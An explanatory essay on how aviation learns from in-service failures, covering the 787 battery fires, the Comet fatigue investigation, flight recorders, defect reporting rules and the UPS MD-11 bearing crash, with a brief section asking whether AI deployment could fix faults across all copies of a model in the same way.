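# How aviation turns rare in-service failures into fleet-wide fixes, and whether AI deployment can do the same

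## How airliners are kept safe after certification

Continued airworthiness is the work of keeping a type of aircraft safe after a regulator has approved its design. Together, manufacturers, airlines, regulators and accident investigators gather evidence of what goes wrong in service, judge whether the same thing could happen to other aircraft of that design, and change all of them if it could. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ranked this work above writing rules and certifying new aircraft because it has the most immediate effect on aircraft already flying, according to *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a chapter of a 1998 National Academies study.

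A regulator approves a design first and individual aircraft afterwards. The approved design is legally called the type design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type design* section, it consists of the drawings and specifications, the dimensions, materials and processes that determine the structure's strength, and a set of airworthiness limitations, such as the age at which an airline must retire a part. The company that holds the approval, usually the manufacturer, is called the design approval holder, and it stays responsible for the design for as long as the aircraft fly. A fleet is all the aircraft in service that share a type design, whoever operates them. (FAA engineers use the word more narrowly, for the aircraft that a particular hazard affects.) A mistake in the drawings affects every aircraft in the fleet, so a battery fire in Boston is urgent news for an airline in Tokyo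 that flies the same design.

### Why certification misses faults

US regulators aim for each safety-critical system to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. Flight testing is too short to show that a system meets this target. The first version of the Boeing 787 flew 4,645 hours in flight testing, according to the software vendor Siemens. If engineers see no failure of some kind in T hours, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3/T per hour. For 4,645 hours, that limit is roughly one failure per 1,500 hours. Showing a rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

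So the certification figure comes mostly from analysis. Engineers list how a system could fail, estimate how often each part will fail, and combine the estimates, using rig tests and inspections to support the inputs. The result is only as good as its assumptions, which get their first serious test in airline service. Boeing counts more than 4.2 million revenue flights by the 787 family. Even at one hour per flight, much shorter than a typical long-haul flight, that is 900 times the hours flown in the flight-test programme.

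Boeing badly underestimated how often the 787's lithium-ion batteries would fail. During certification, it calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, maintenance workers in Boston saw smoke coming from the battery case of a parked Japan Airlines 787 and two flames at its electrical connector, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A battery on a second 787 failed later that month. By then the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said in remarks reported by Air Cargo Next. All 787s worldwide then stayed on the ground for almost four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014).

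At the rate Boeing estimated, 100,000 hours should have produced about 0.01 events, and the chance of two or more was around one in 20,000, so a wrong estimate is a more likely explanation than bad luck. If the true rate was about one event in 50,000 hours, as experience in service suggested, 4,645 hours of test flying had only about a 9 percent chance of producing even one event. Flight testing could therefore easily miss a fault that grounded the fleet within its first 100,000 hours.

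The Japan Transport Safety Board traced part of the error to a single test, in which a short circuit inside the battery did not develop into thermal runaway, the self-feeding heating that can spread from cell to cell. Because of that result, the safety assessment omitted internal short circuits. But the test's battery box had no ground wire, unlike the aircraft's, so more hours of the same test would not have helped. The NTSB later concluded that the Boston fire had begun with an internal short circuit in one cell.

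Other faults take time to develop. Metal fatigue is the classic case, and it destroyed early models of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Manufacturers can now test for fatigue by simulating more flights than any aircraft in service has made. Boeing put a 787 airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, ten times as many as the most-flown 787 has made, and reports no fatigue in the composite structure. Such tests are less useful for wear that depends on how an airline maintains its aircraft. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after the jackscrew that moves its horizontal stabiliser failed. The NTSB identified several certification issues from the crash, including that people had made maintenance decisions without considering the assumptions behind the design.

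Airliners in service can also meet combinations of weather that test pilots never encounter. A twin-turboprop Embraer EMB-120 crashed at Monroe, Michigan, in January 1997. In November 1998 a Saab 340A carrying 31 people through icing conditions over Australia rolled 126 degrees to the left and dropped 2,300 feet before its pilots recovered. According to Defense Daily's *"Most Wanted" list of safety improvements to be part of overall examination*, Australian investigators cited shortcomings in certification and stall warning as well as in pilot awareness and procedures.

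Crews may also handle an aircraft in ways its designers did not expect. In November 2001, the vertical stabiliser of American Airlines flight 587 broke off over New York after the co-pilot pushed hard on the left and right rudder pedals in turn. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) examined these last two airline crashes together with USAir flight 427, which involved a rudder actuator, and TWA flight 800, which involved a fuel tank. The four accidents killed 715 people, 60 percent of all US air carrier deaths from 1994 to 2001. The NTSB still judged the certification process sound and gave it much of the credit for a very safe period. But it found that safety assessments left out some structural failures and some failures in how crew and aircraft interact, and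 that nobody was continuously checking the assumptions made in certification against experience in service. I think these gaps are a strong reason not to treat approval as final.

The FAA has since written part of that check into its procedures. Its *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) requires engineers who study a fault in service to report what they learn about flight controls and pilot responses to the certification staff, who can then correct the assumptions for later designs.

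### Who may do what

The manufacturer knows the design best and has the heaviest duties. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* page, the manufacturer must tell the regulator of any failure, malfunction or defect it learns of in its products, develop a design change to correct any unsafe condition, and build the correction into new aircraft. A product has an unsafe condition when the regulator finds a fault in it whose risk is unacceptable if left uncorrected. The manufacturer can also send airlines a service bulletin, an instruction to inspect or modify aircraft, but it cannot by itself compel them to follow it.

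The airline is responsible for keeping each of its aircraft airworthy, even when it leases the aircraft or pays a contractor to maintain it. It must also comply with every airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or restrict all aircraft of an affected type. Anyone who flies an aircraft in breach of a directive breaks the law.

Two regulators may oversee the same aircraft under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The State of Design is the country whose authority oversees the design, and the State of Registry is the country where the individual aircraft is registered. For an Airbus registered in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency acts for the State of Design and the FAA acts for the State of Registry. The State of Design must send every State of Registry the information it has found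 necessary for safe operation, usually as a directive. Each State of Registry then decides what its own aircraft need. The FAA usually follows the foreign authority, but it can require more or decide that the risk is too low for a US directive. If the FAA discovers a hazard in a foreign design, it must inform the State of Design, but it can act without waiting for a reply.

This division leaves a gap around service bulletins. *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), an ICAO paper presented by Brazil, points out that many countries make manufacturers' bulletins mandatory under their own law. But the State of Design has no duty to supply them. Airlines get them on commercial terms, which politics or a contract dispute can disrupt.

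The accident investigator has the least power to compel changes. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident, recommends changes, and can publicly criticise the FAA, as it did over the 787, but it cannot order a change to an aircraft. US law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

Within the FAA, engineers can calculate the risk and a review board can call for a directive, but only the Administrator can decide on the strongest measure, grounding an airplane, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). No numerical threshold triggers that decision, and the study's committee thought that none should. In a 1984 ruling on the FAA's liability, the US Supreme Court held that the agency's duty is "to promote safety in air transportation, not to ensure it", and that the manufacturer and the operator have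 the duty to make an aircraft conform to the rules.

### From an event to an order

The work runs through six links, and each turns one kind of information into another:

1. Accident investigators start with wreckage, recordings and witnesses, and produce a probable cause and recommendations.
2. Airlines, repair stations and manufacturers report the defects they find, and the regulator gets a record that its engineers can search for repeated failures.
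3. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused harm and did not) in confidence, and analysts turn their accounts into warnings for people who can correct the problem.
4. Airlines take the recorded data of ordinary flights and extract departures from normal operation, including ones that no crew reported.
5. Engineers combine an event with the size, use and remaining life of the fleet, and give a review board an estimate of the harm to expect if nobody acts.
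6. The regulator starts from a finding that an unsafe condition exists, and issues a directive that binds every operator of the affected aircraft under its authority.

The first four links supply evidence and the last two act on it, but the steps don't always happen in that order. FAA engineers sort incoming events by urgency, and if one points to an immediate danger, they can start an emergency directive before finishing the risk analysis. They close events of negligible risk but keep the records, because a fault that looks trivial once may look more serious if it recurs. One event may also reveal several causes. A badly designed part calls for a change to the fleet, while engineers refer a factory lapse to the staff who oversee the manufacturer and an air traffic control problem to another part of the agency.

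After a directive takes effect, engineers check the data to see whether airlines have carried it out and whether the failures have stopped. The FAA compares the whole arrangement to a control system, in which sensors measure a process, a controller decides what to change, and actuators make the change, which the sensors then measure. The comparison is useful because it shows how each link can fail. The regulator needs reports to detect a fault and authority over operators to get it fixed.

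### Models, weights and agents

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also go into service in large numbers from a common design. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running code or sending messages, rather than only producing text.

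A developer can run many copies of the same model weights at once, for many customers. A fault in the weights is present in every copy, much as a fault in an airliner's type design is present throughout the fleet. Developers test a model before release, but users bring requests, documents and tools that the tests did not include, and some faults first appear in use.

The aviation industry tries to learn from a failure in one aircraft and correct the others before they fail in the same way. Doing the same for AI raises the questions of who would hear of the first failure, who could find its cause, and who could correct every copy still running, including copies the developer does not control.

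## Accident investigation, from the Comet to flight recorders

An accident investigator starts with one destroyed aircraft and has to find out whether others of its type are in danger. The standard example is the de Havilland Comet, partly because the people responsible for it got the answer wrong the first time. A Comet registered G-ALYP began the world's first scheduled jet passenger service on 2 May 1952, for the British state airline BOAC, and crashed into the Mediterranean twenty months later.

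To fly economically, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day. At that height, its cabin pressure was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) above the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Each flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin once.

### Two losses in three months

On 10 January 1954, the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba while climbing through about 27,000 feet on its way from Rome to London. Its last radio message stopped in mid-sentence, and all 35 people aboard died.

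BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services at once. Its engineers then formed a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that advised the government on certifying British aircraft. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee considered vibrating control surfaces, overload from gusts, faulty flying controls, fatigue, a burst window and engine fire, and thought fire was the most likely cause.

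The committee looked at fatigue, but mainly in the wing. Gusts load a wing many times on each flight, while pressure loads the cabin only once, and a Comet wing under test had already cracked. The cabin seemed safe because de Havilland had put a test section through 18,000 pressurisations.

De Havilland's engineers recommended more than 60 modifications, according to the history site This Day in Aviation. One was steel plating around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although no blade in that type of engine had ever failed. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, recommended a return to normal service while admitting that nobody had found the cause. It also couldn't rule out a link with the loss of another Comet near Calcutta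 in May 1953, which an Indian court had attributed to a thunderstorm.

Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples while climbing towards 35,000 feet, and all 21 people aboard died. Engineers had modified this aircraft after the Elba crash, and in February they had tested its cabin at 11 psi, a third above working pressure. G-ALYP had undergone the same test two months before it was lost. Such a test shows that a cabin is strong enough when tested, but gives little idea of how many more flights it will last.

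The minister withdrew the Comet's certificate on 12 April. The Court of Inquiry later blamed nobody for the return to service, since experts had dealt with every danger they could think of and no country routinely grounded a type after one unexplained accident. That seems fair as a judgement on negligence. But the modifications could address only the causes that experts suspected, and a misleading test had led them to all but rule out the real one. Flights also resumed before the Royal Navy had raised the front of G-ALYP's fuselage, and the most important piece of wreckage didn't come up until August.

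### The tank test

The government then gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, directed by Sir Arnold Hall. His staff noticed that both aircraft had failed near the top of their climb. They also reasoned that the modifications, although they had not fixed the problem, had ruled out many other possible causes. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin by pressurizing it repeatedly.

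Metal fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads that the metal could easily bear once. Each time the load is applied, a tiny crack at some flaw grows a little. The remaining sound metal has to carry more of the load, until it suddenly tears. The higher the stress (force per unit area) relative to the metal's strength, the fewer load cycles this takes.

A hole in a stretched sheet raises the stress around it, because the force that the missing metal would have carried has to go around the edge. Engineers call this a stress concentration. At the edge of a small round hole in a wide sheet, the stress is three times the average, and it can be higher still at a tight corner. A bolt hole close to a window corner further raises the stress in metal where it is already high.

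For the test, the RAE took G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers built a 112-foot steel tank around it that held 200,000 gallons, according to a newsreel commentary archived by Learning on Screen (1954). They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight, while hydraulic rams bent the wings as gusts would. If the cabin had been full of air, it would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb when it burst. Water barely compresses, so a cabin that bursts under water leaves a tear that engineers can study and repair.

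After 1,830 simulated flights, the skin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that a crack had been open for several cycles before the final tear. The tear happened during one of the periodic tests at higher pressure, but the Court judged that a few more ordinary cycles would also have caused it.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles | What happened |
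|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 | fatigue failure at a window corner |
| G-ALYU | 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) | fatigue failure at a window corner |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | broke up off Elba |
| G-ALYY | 900 | broke up near Naples |

De Havilland had expected the cabin to last 10,000 flights. The investigators also had to explain why G-ALYU had survived more than twice as many cycles as either lost aircraft. P. B. Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, pointed out that the tank test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. He thought 3,060 flights in the test might equal about 2,500 in service.

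He attributed the rest to scatter, the variation in life among structures built to the same drawings. Sheets differ slightly in thickness, and rivet holes in finish. Experience suggested that, at such high stress, the strongest example would last at least nine times as long as the weakest. The lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of only 3.4.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, wasn't convinced. He argued that two failures at around 1,000 flights were improbable if 3,000 was a fair average. His objection was reasonable because a single test can't show whether the cabin in the tank was typical or unusually strong. But Tye could not name another cause, and he accepted that fatigue would become the most probable explanation if investigators ruled out everything else.

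The wreckage made the case much stronger. RAE staff dropped wooden models from a balloon to see how a Comet that broke at the cabin would fall, and the pieces came down much as the wreckage had. The staff then extended the search back along the flight path towards Rome. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows over the aerials of a radio direction finder. The cabin had first split there, and metallurgists found fatigue at a bolt hole near a corner of the rear window. Paint and scratches that the cabin left on the wings showed that the wings were still in place when the cabin burst.

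Investigators could not check the Naples aircraft in the same way because it lay more than 3,000 feet underwater. The Court said only that the cause of that crash was possibly the same.

Analysts still differ over what started the crack in G-ALYP. The Court thought the bolt hole more probable but could not exclude the opposite corner of the window, where workers had accidentally made a crack about 0.2 inches long during construction and drilled a hole to stop it from spreading. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* emphasises the squarish shape of the windows. The 1997 paper *Fatigue Failure of the de Havilland Comet I* used fracture mechanics, the mathematics of how cracks grow, to estimate the size of the original flaw. The result, about a tenth of a millimetre, is consistent with the manufacturing methods of the time. On that reading, workmanship may deserve more of the blame than popular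 accounts of square windows suggest.

The metallurgist A. J. Murphy told the inquiry that he saw no need to pursue "the last final speck", because he thought the stress around the windows was so high that cracks could have started in several places. He was right as far as protecting the fleet was concerned. A cleaner bolt hole might have kept one aircraft flying longer, but every Comet 1 had the same highly stressed window corners.

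### Why de Havilland's own test misled

De Havilland exceeded the British rules, which required a cabin designed to withstand twice its working pressure and proof-tested to one and a third times its working pressure. The company designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested to double. The company and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin that survived double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

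In 1953, as engineers began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, de Havilland put a test section through 18,000 cycles. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights. The apparent margin was misleading because the company had earlier taken the same section to double pressure, which had changed the metal.

The explanation came out of an argument between the RAE and de Havilland about stress. After the tank failure, RAE engineers attached strain gauges near the window corners and estimated a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin at normal pressure. The alloy breaks at about 65,000 psi. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, which hid the peak at the edge. The company objected that the RAE's figure had to be wrong, because it implied 86,000 psi at double pressure, well above the breaking point, and the test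 section had survived that pressure.

However, aluminium alloy can stretch permanently before it breaks. At double pressure, the metal at the corners of the test section stretched and passed some of its load to the metal around it. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots. Each later pressurisation had to overcome that squeeze before it could put the metal under tension, so the peak tension was lower and fatigue took much longer. This answered de Havilland's objection and explained most of the gap between 18,000 cycles and 3,060. The Court called it at least a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead near the windows of the test section may also have altered the result, though nobody could tell in which direction.

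De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, knew that an earlier overload might lengthen the section's life. He thought the margin was big enough to cover this effect, and the Court found his view reasonable given what engineers knew in 1953. But he had no measure of the effect, so he couldn't know how much of the margin applied to Comets that had never been taken to double pressure.

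Walker had no such doubts after the tank test. When a lawyer for the pilots' association asked him for the cabin's maximum safe life, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Comet Inquiry* (1954). De Havilland promised to use a thicker skin and redesign the windows. The Comet returned to airline service as the Comet 4 four years after the grounding.

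The finding also affected aircraft that de Havilland had not built. The Air Registration Board decided to require two airframes of each new prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, British rules from 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin not already used for strength testing. The modifications made after the Elba crash could have taught other manufacturers very little, because each was based on a guess about a single aircraft. Once the RAE had reproduced the failure, any company building a pressurised airliner knew what to test and which mistake to avoid.

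Design philosophy was also changing. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, in which engineers set the number of flights after which critical parts need repair or replacement. Boeing designed the 707 to be "fail-safe", with spare load paths and features to stop cracks from spreading. Modern rules combine the two ideas as "damage tolerance", which requires an aircraft to stay safe with certain kinds of damage until the next inspection finds the damage.

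### Flight recorders

The Comet investigators had no recording of either flight. In 1954 David Warren, an Australian scientist who had joined discussions of the Comet losses, proposed that airliners carry a device to record cockpit voices. He later built a prototype that also stored instrument readings. US regulators began to require flight data recorders in the late 1950s and cockpit voice recorders in the 1960s.

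Early data recorders scratched a handful of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and heading, onto metal foil. A modern one takes readings from sensors all over the aircraft, including the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces those controls move. US rules require at least 88 types of measurement on newer airliners, and the recorder keeps the last 25 hours. (Airlines also study these data after ordinary flights, without waiting for an accident.)

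The voice recorder picks up sound from the pilots' microphones and from another in the cockpit, which captures alarms, engine noise and the click of switches. Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound. When an Alaska Airlines 737 lost a door plug in January 2024, the recorder kept running after landing and recorded over the crew's conversation during the emergency. Regulators are moving to a 25-hour minimum.

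Both recorders keep their data on memory chips inside an armoured and insulated capsule, usually near the tail, which tends to be damaged least in a crash. Under current standards the capsule must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and the pressure 6,000 metres under the sea. An underwater beacon sends pulses for at least 90 days.

Air France flight 447 shows how much flight recorders can add to an investigation. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Automatic messages from the aircraft indicated that it had lost reliable airspeed readings, probably because ice had blocked its speed probes, and regulators ordered airlines to replace probes of that kind. Nearly two years later, search teams recovered the recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres. The data showed that after the readings failed,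 the pilot flying had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered from the stall. New probes made the loss of airspeed readings less likely, but pilots also needed better training in how to respond to it and how to recover from a stall.

A recorder would probably have helped with the Comet by showing whether a gust or a violent control movement came before the break-up. The RAE would still have needed the wreckage and the tank to measure the stress at the corner of a window. Recorders can also stop too soon. Both recorders on the Jeju Air 737 that crashed at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024 stopped about four minutes before the impact.

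### Investigation without blame

The British government asked the court investigating the Comet crashes to consider negligence as well as cause. De Havilland, BOAC and the Air Registration Board all had barristers at the hearings, and the court cleared everyone.

Modern investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, which first adopted the annex in 1951. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can still pursue those in separate proceedings. Mechanics have good reason to say less if they expect investigators to hand their statements to a prosecutor, and manufacturers facing lawsuits have good reason to guard their documents. The annex therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes. A national authority can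 still release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

The country where the accident happens normally leads the investigation, though it can delegate it to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint an accredited representative. They can examine the wreckage, follow the analysis of the recorders and comment on the draft report, and they can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. The Comet investigations already worked roughly this way. Italy handed the Elba investigation to Britain within days and kept two accredited representatives at both the Elba and Naples inquiries, while South Africa appointed two for Naples, according to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates.

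Giving the country of design a place in an investigation brings in the engineers who know the aircraft best, though they may also have the most to lose from the findings. De Havilland's part in the Comet investigation supports including them. The company repaired G-ALYU so that the RAE could test it again, and its objection to the stress figures helped expose the flaw in the company's own test.

But manufacturers should not be in charge of accident investigations. The committee that cleared the Comet to fly again consisted of the company that built it, the airline that flew it and the board that had recommended its certificate, and all three were confident in the cabin. The RAE had advised on the Comet's wing but, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, knew almost nothing else about the aircraft's design. Its staff were willing to test whether the cabin was sound, which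 everyone else had assumed.

Like the NTSB, the Comet court could only recommend changes, and it was up to the minister and the Air Registration Board to act. Under Annex 13, an authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The change itself can take much longer. TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996 after vapour ignited in a fuel tank, and that December the NTSB urged the FAA to make the vapour in airliners' tanks less flammable. The FAA concentrated at first on removing sources of ignition, and did not issue a rule on flammability until July 2008.

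## Compulsory reports of defects

Mechanics regularly find cracks, leaks and broken parts in airliners in service. Under US and European law, airlines and manufacturers must report the serious ones, so that regulators can notice a recurring fault before it destroys an aircraft. These rules did not prevent the crash of UPS Flight 2976 at Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, although the part that failed first had already broken at least ten times on other aircraft of the same type.

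### Who must report what

In the United States, section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires design approval holders such as Boeing to report any failure of their product that has caused one of 13 listed kinds of occurrence, and any defect in a product already delivered that could cause one. The list includes engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, and leaks of flammable fluid near a source of ignition. It also includes significant defects in the aircraft's primary structure that arise in the structure itself, for instance through fatigue or corrosion, which are especially relevant to the Louisville crash. Companies can leave out failures that they blame on bad maintenance or know someone else has reported.

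The company has 24 hours to report, starting only when it determines that a reportable failure has happened. If its engineers decide that a broken part doesn't belong on the list, the company doesn't have to report it to the FAA under this section.

Section 121.703 requires airlines to report 17 kinds of failure, including smoke in the cabin, false fire warnings in flight, structural damage that needs major repair, and cracks beyond the limit that the manufacturer or the FAA accepts. An airline must also report anything else that it believes has endangered an aircraft or may do so. It must not withhold a report because some details are missing. The FAA calls these service difficulty reports and puts them in a database that anyone can search online.

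The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 covers more people than the two US sections and requires more follow-up after a report. Individual pilots, mechanics, engineers and air traffic controllers must report, and they have some legal protection when they do. Most report to their employer, which then tells the authority. If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months. The US sections set no timetable for analysis.

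| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 21.3 | design approval holder | 24 hours after it determines that a reportable failure occurred | FAA |
| 14 CFR 121.703 | airline | 96 hours after the end of each 24-hour reporting period | FAA office in Oklahoma City |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | individuals, then their organisations | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the organisation | national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, then a shared European database |

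FAA manager Brian Knaup testified that more than 20,000 service difficulty reports a year concern Boeing aircraft (Rosenblatt, *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*). Boeing also files about 4,000 reports a year under a continued operational safety agreement it signed with the FAA in 2005. About half describe potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to an airworthiness directive, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). That is roughly one directive for every 40 to 80 Boeing reports, so FAA engineers spend most of their review time on reports that don't lead to one.

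### Searching for a pattern

In a service difficulty report, the airline briefly describes the failure and identifies the aircraft, the date, the stage of flight, and the part and the system it belongs to. It also gives the apparent cause (such as wear or a crack), any emergency procedure the crew used, and what mechanics did with the part.

Suppose an FAA engineer receives a report of a broken bearing in an engine mount and wants to know whether it has happened before. The engineer can filter the database by aircraft model and then by system code, which comes from a numbering scheme that airlines and manufacturers share. Chapter 54, for example, covers engine housings and the pylons that attach engines to wings. The engineer can narrow the results by searching for the part number, then read the free-text descriptions for words such as "cracked" or "protruding", and repeat the search for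 related models that use a similar part.

Each step can miss something. Two mechanics looking at the same mount may file the damage differently, one under the bearing and the other under the fitting around it. At the NTSB's May 2026 hearing on the Louisville crash, FAA witnesses acknowledged that sparse or inconsistent entries limit what the data can show about trends. AVweb's *NTSB*, an account of the hearing's first day, mentions inconsistent part names and coding.

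The database also has no count of successful flights, because airlines report only the bearings that break. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* gives figures for five MD-11 bearing failures between 2002 and 2009, on aircraft that had made between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. Five failures among 50 bearings of that age would be alarming, while five among several thousand might point to a few bad parts. To tell which is closer, an engineer needs to know how many flights the unbroken bearings had made. Even the figures for the broken ones may mislead, because a replacement bearing has made fewer flights than its aircraft.

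Because the FAA receives so many reports and has no simple way to turn them into rates, it relies partly on how often a defect is reported to decide which trends to analyse. Knaup testified that the agency would analyse the trend for smoke in the cockpit, which airlines report about 100 times a year, but not for a broken bearing reported four times in 14 years. At 20,000 reports a year, those four would be about one in every 70,000 reports.

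I think report frequency is a poor test for this kind of failure. Smoke has many causes and crews usually notice it, whereas a broken part deep inside an engine mount may go unseen for years. Because the MD-11 fleet was also small, even a dangerous weakness would have produced few reports.

### Ten broken bearings

The MD-11 is a three-engine wide-body that McDonnell Douglas developed from its DC-10. Boeing became responsible for the design when it bought the company in 1997. Each wing engine hangs from a pylon fixed to the wing at three points. At the rear point, two metal rings called lugs sit one behind the other around a single spherical bearing, a steel ball inside a collar called a race. A bolt through the ball connects the lugs to the wing. The ball can turn inside the race, which helps spread the load evenly between the lugs.

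The grease groove around the race's inner surface was a weak point. On the accident aircraft, fatigue cracks started along the groove's edge around the whole circumference and covered about 75% of the fracture surface, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. The race split in two, the load on the lugs became uneven, and the lugs also developed fatigue cracks.

On 4 November 2025 both lugs broke just after the pilots raised the nose for take-off. The left engine and its pylon tore away and passed over the fuselage. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet before it hit buildings beyond the runway. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

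NTSB investigators then went through old records and found ten earlier failures of the same kind of bearing. The first was in 2002.

| Date | Flights made by the aircraft | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | race broken in half, front lug bent | Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and the whole rear fitting later; investigators found no sign of a safety review |
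| August 2007 | 8,663 | race broken | FedEx told the FAA; Boeing approved the repair, but investigators found no sign that it knew the bearing had broken |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | race broken, lug cracked | Boeing reviewed the event and told the FAA it was "not a safety issue" |
| December 2022 | not published | bearing failure on a FedEx aircraft | neither Boeing nor the FAA received a report |

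In August and September 2007, mechanics at two airlines found the same part broken on two aircraft. The FAA had a report of the first failure and Boeing had a report of the second, but apparently nobody at Boeing connected them. Boeing could have searched the FAA's public database, and the NTSB questioned the company about its use of those reports, according to Air Data News.

Airlines told Boeing about seven of the ten failures and the FAA about four. They reported only two to both. NTSB member Tom Chapman said the FAA should have been told about all ten, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps* (2026).

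Some failures probably went unrecorded because nobody had looked closely enough. When UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found races out of position on three of them, a sign that those races had broken. One round of inspections at one airline added three cases to the ten that investigators had found in more than two decades of records from the whole fleet.

### How Boeing judged the danger

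Boeing's safety review board gave several reasons for its 2007 verdict. It held that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail, that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug did break, the other would hold the engine. It also held that mechanics would find any problem, because they inspected the mount every 30 months, alternating between general and detailed visual inspections.

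The most important argument, about the second lug, was wrong. A spare load path helps if the second part is still sound when the first breaks, but both lugs depended on the same bearing, so a single broken bearing race could damage both. Two of the earlier failures had already bent a lug and left a gap of about 0.03 inches between the two lugs.

FAA adviser Melanie Violette testified that the FAA had also expected a broken lug to be obvious and the other lug to carry the load. She said the agency's safety process had never received the information that a lug had cracked in September 2007, and that the decision might have been different if it had. Boeing's reasoning did include an analysis of lug cracks, so if Violette is right, the FAA saw a calculation of how a crack would behave but never learned that mechanics had found one.

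UPS carried out the inspections less often than Boeing had assumed. Its maintenance programme required both kinds of visual inspection every 72 months, and mechanics had last done them on the accident aircraft on 28 October 2021, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025). Mechanics also lubricated the pylon bearings 17 days before the crash. UPS has since argued that a bearing can fail without any visible movement, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*. If so, even a check every 30 months could have missed the failure.

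Boeing responded to the broken races by redesigning the part without the groove. In May 2008 it told airlines about the new bearing in a service letter. Manufacturers normally use service letters for routine information and service bulletins for more serious matters. The letter covered only the September 2007 event and left out the cracked lug.

Boeing issued a revised letter on 7 February 2011. By then it knew of more failures, and told airlines about four on three aircraft. It described how the two halves of a broken race could slide out beyond the lugs, and said it had updated the maintenance manual so that mechanics would look for this. It still wrote that such a failure would not result in a "safety of flight condition". It recommended the new bearing only when an old one needed replacing, and airlines could still fit another of the old design. The letter didn't mention damage to the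 lugs either.

UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to act. The updated manual described how to check the bearing, but UPS said in its submission to the NTSB that Boeing never added the new check to the maintenance schedule, which would have required airlines to do it (Funk, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, 2026). A mechanic at ST Engineering, the contractor that maintained UPS's MD-11s, told investigators he had never heard of the 2011 letter (Bloomberg News, *NTSB says UPS didn’t act after 2011 Boeing letter on defect*, 2026).

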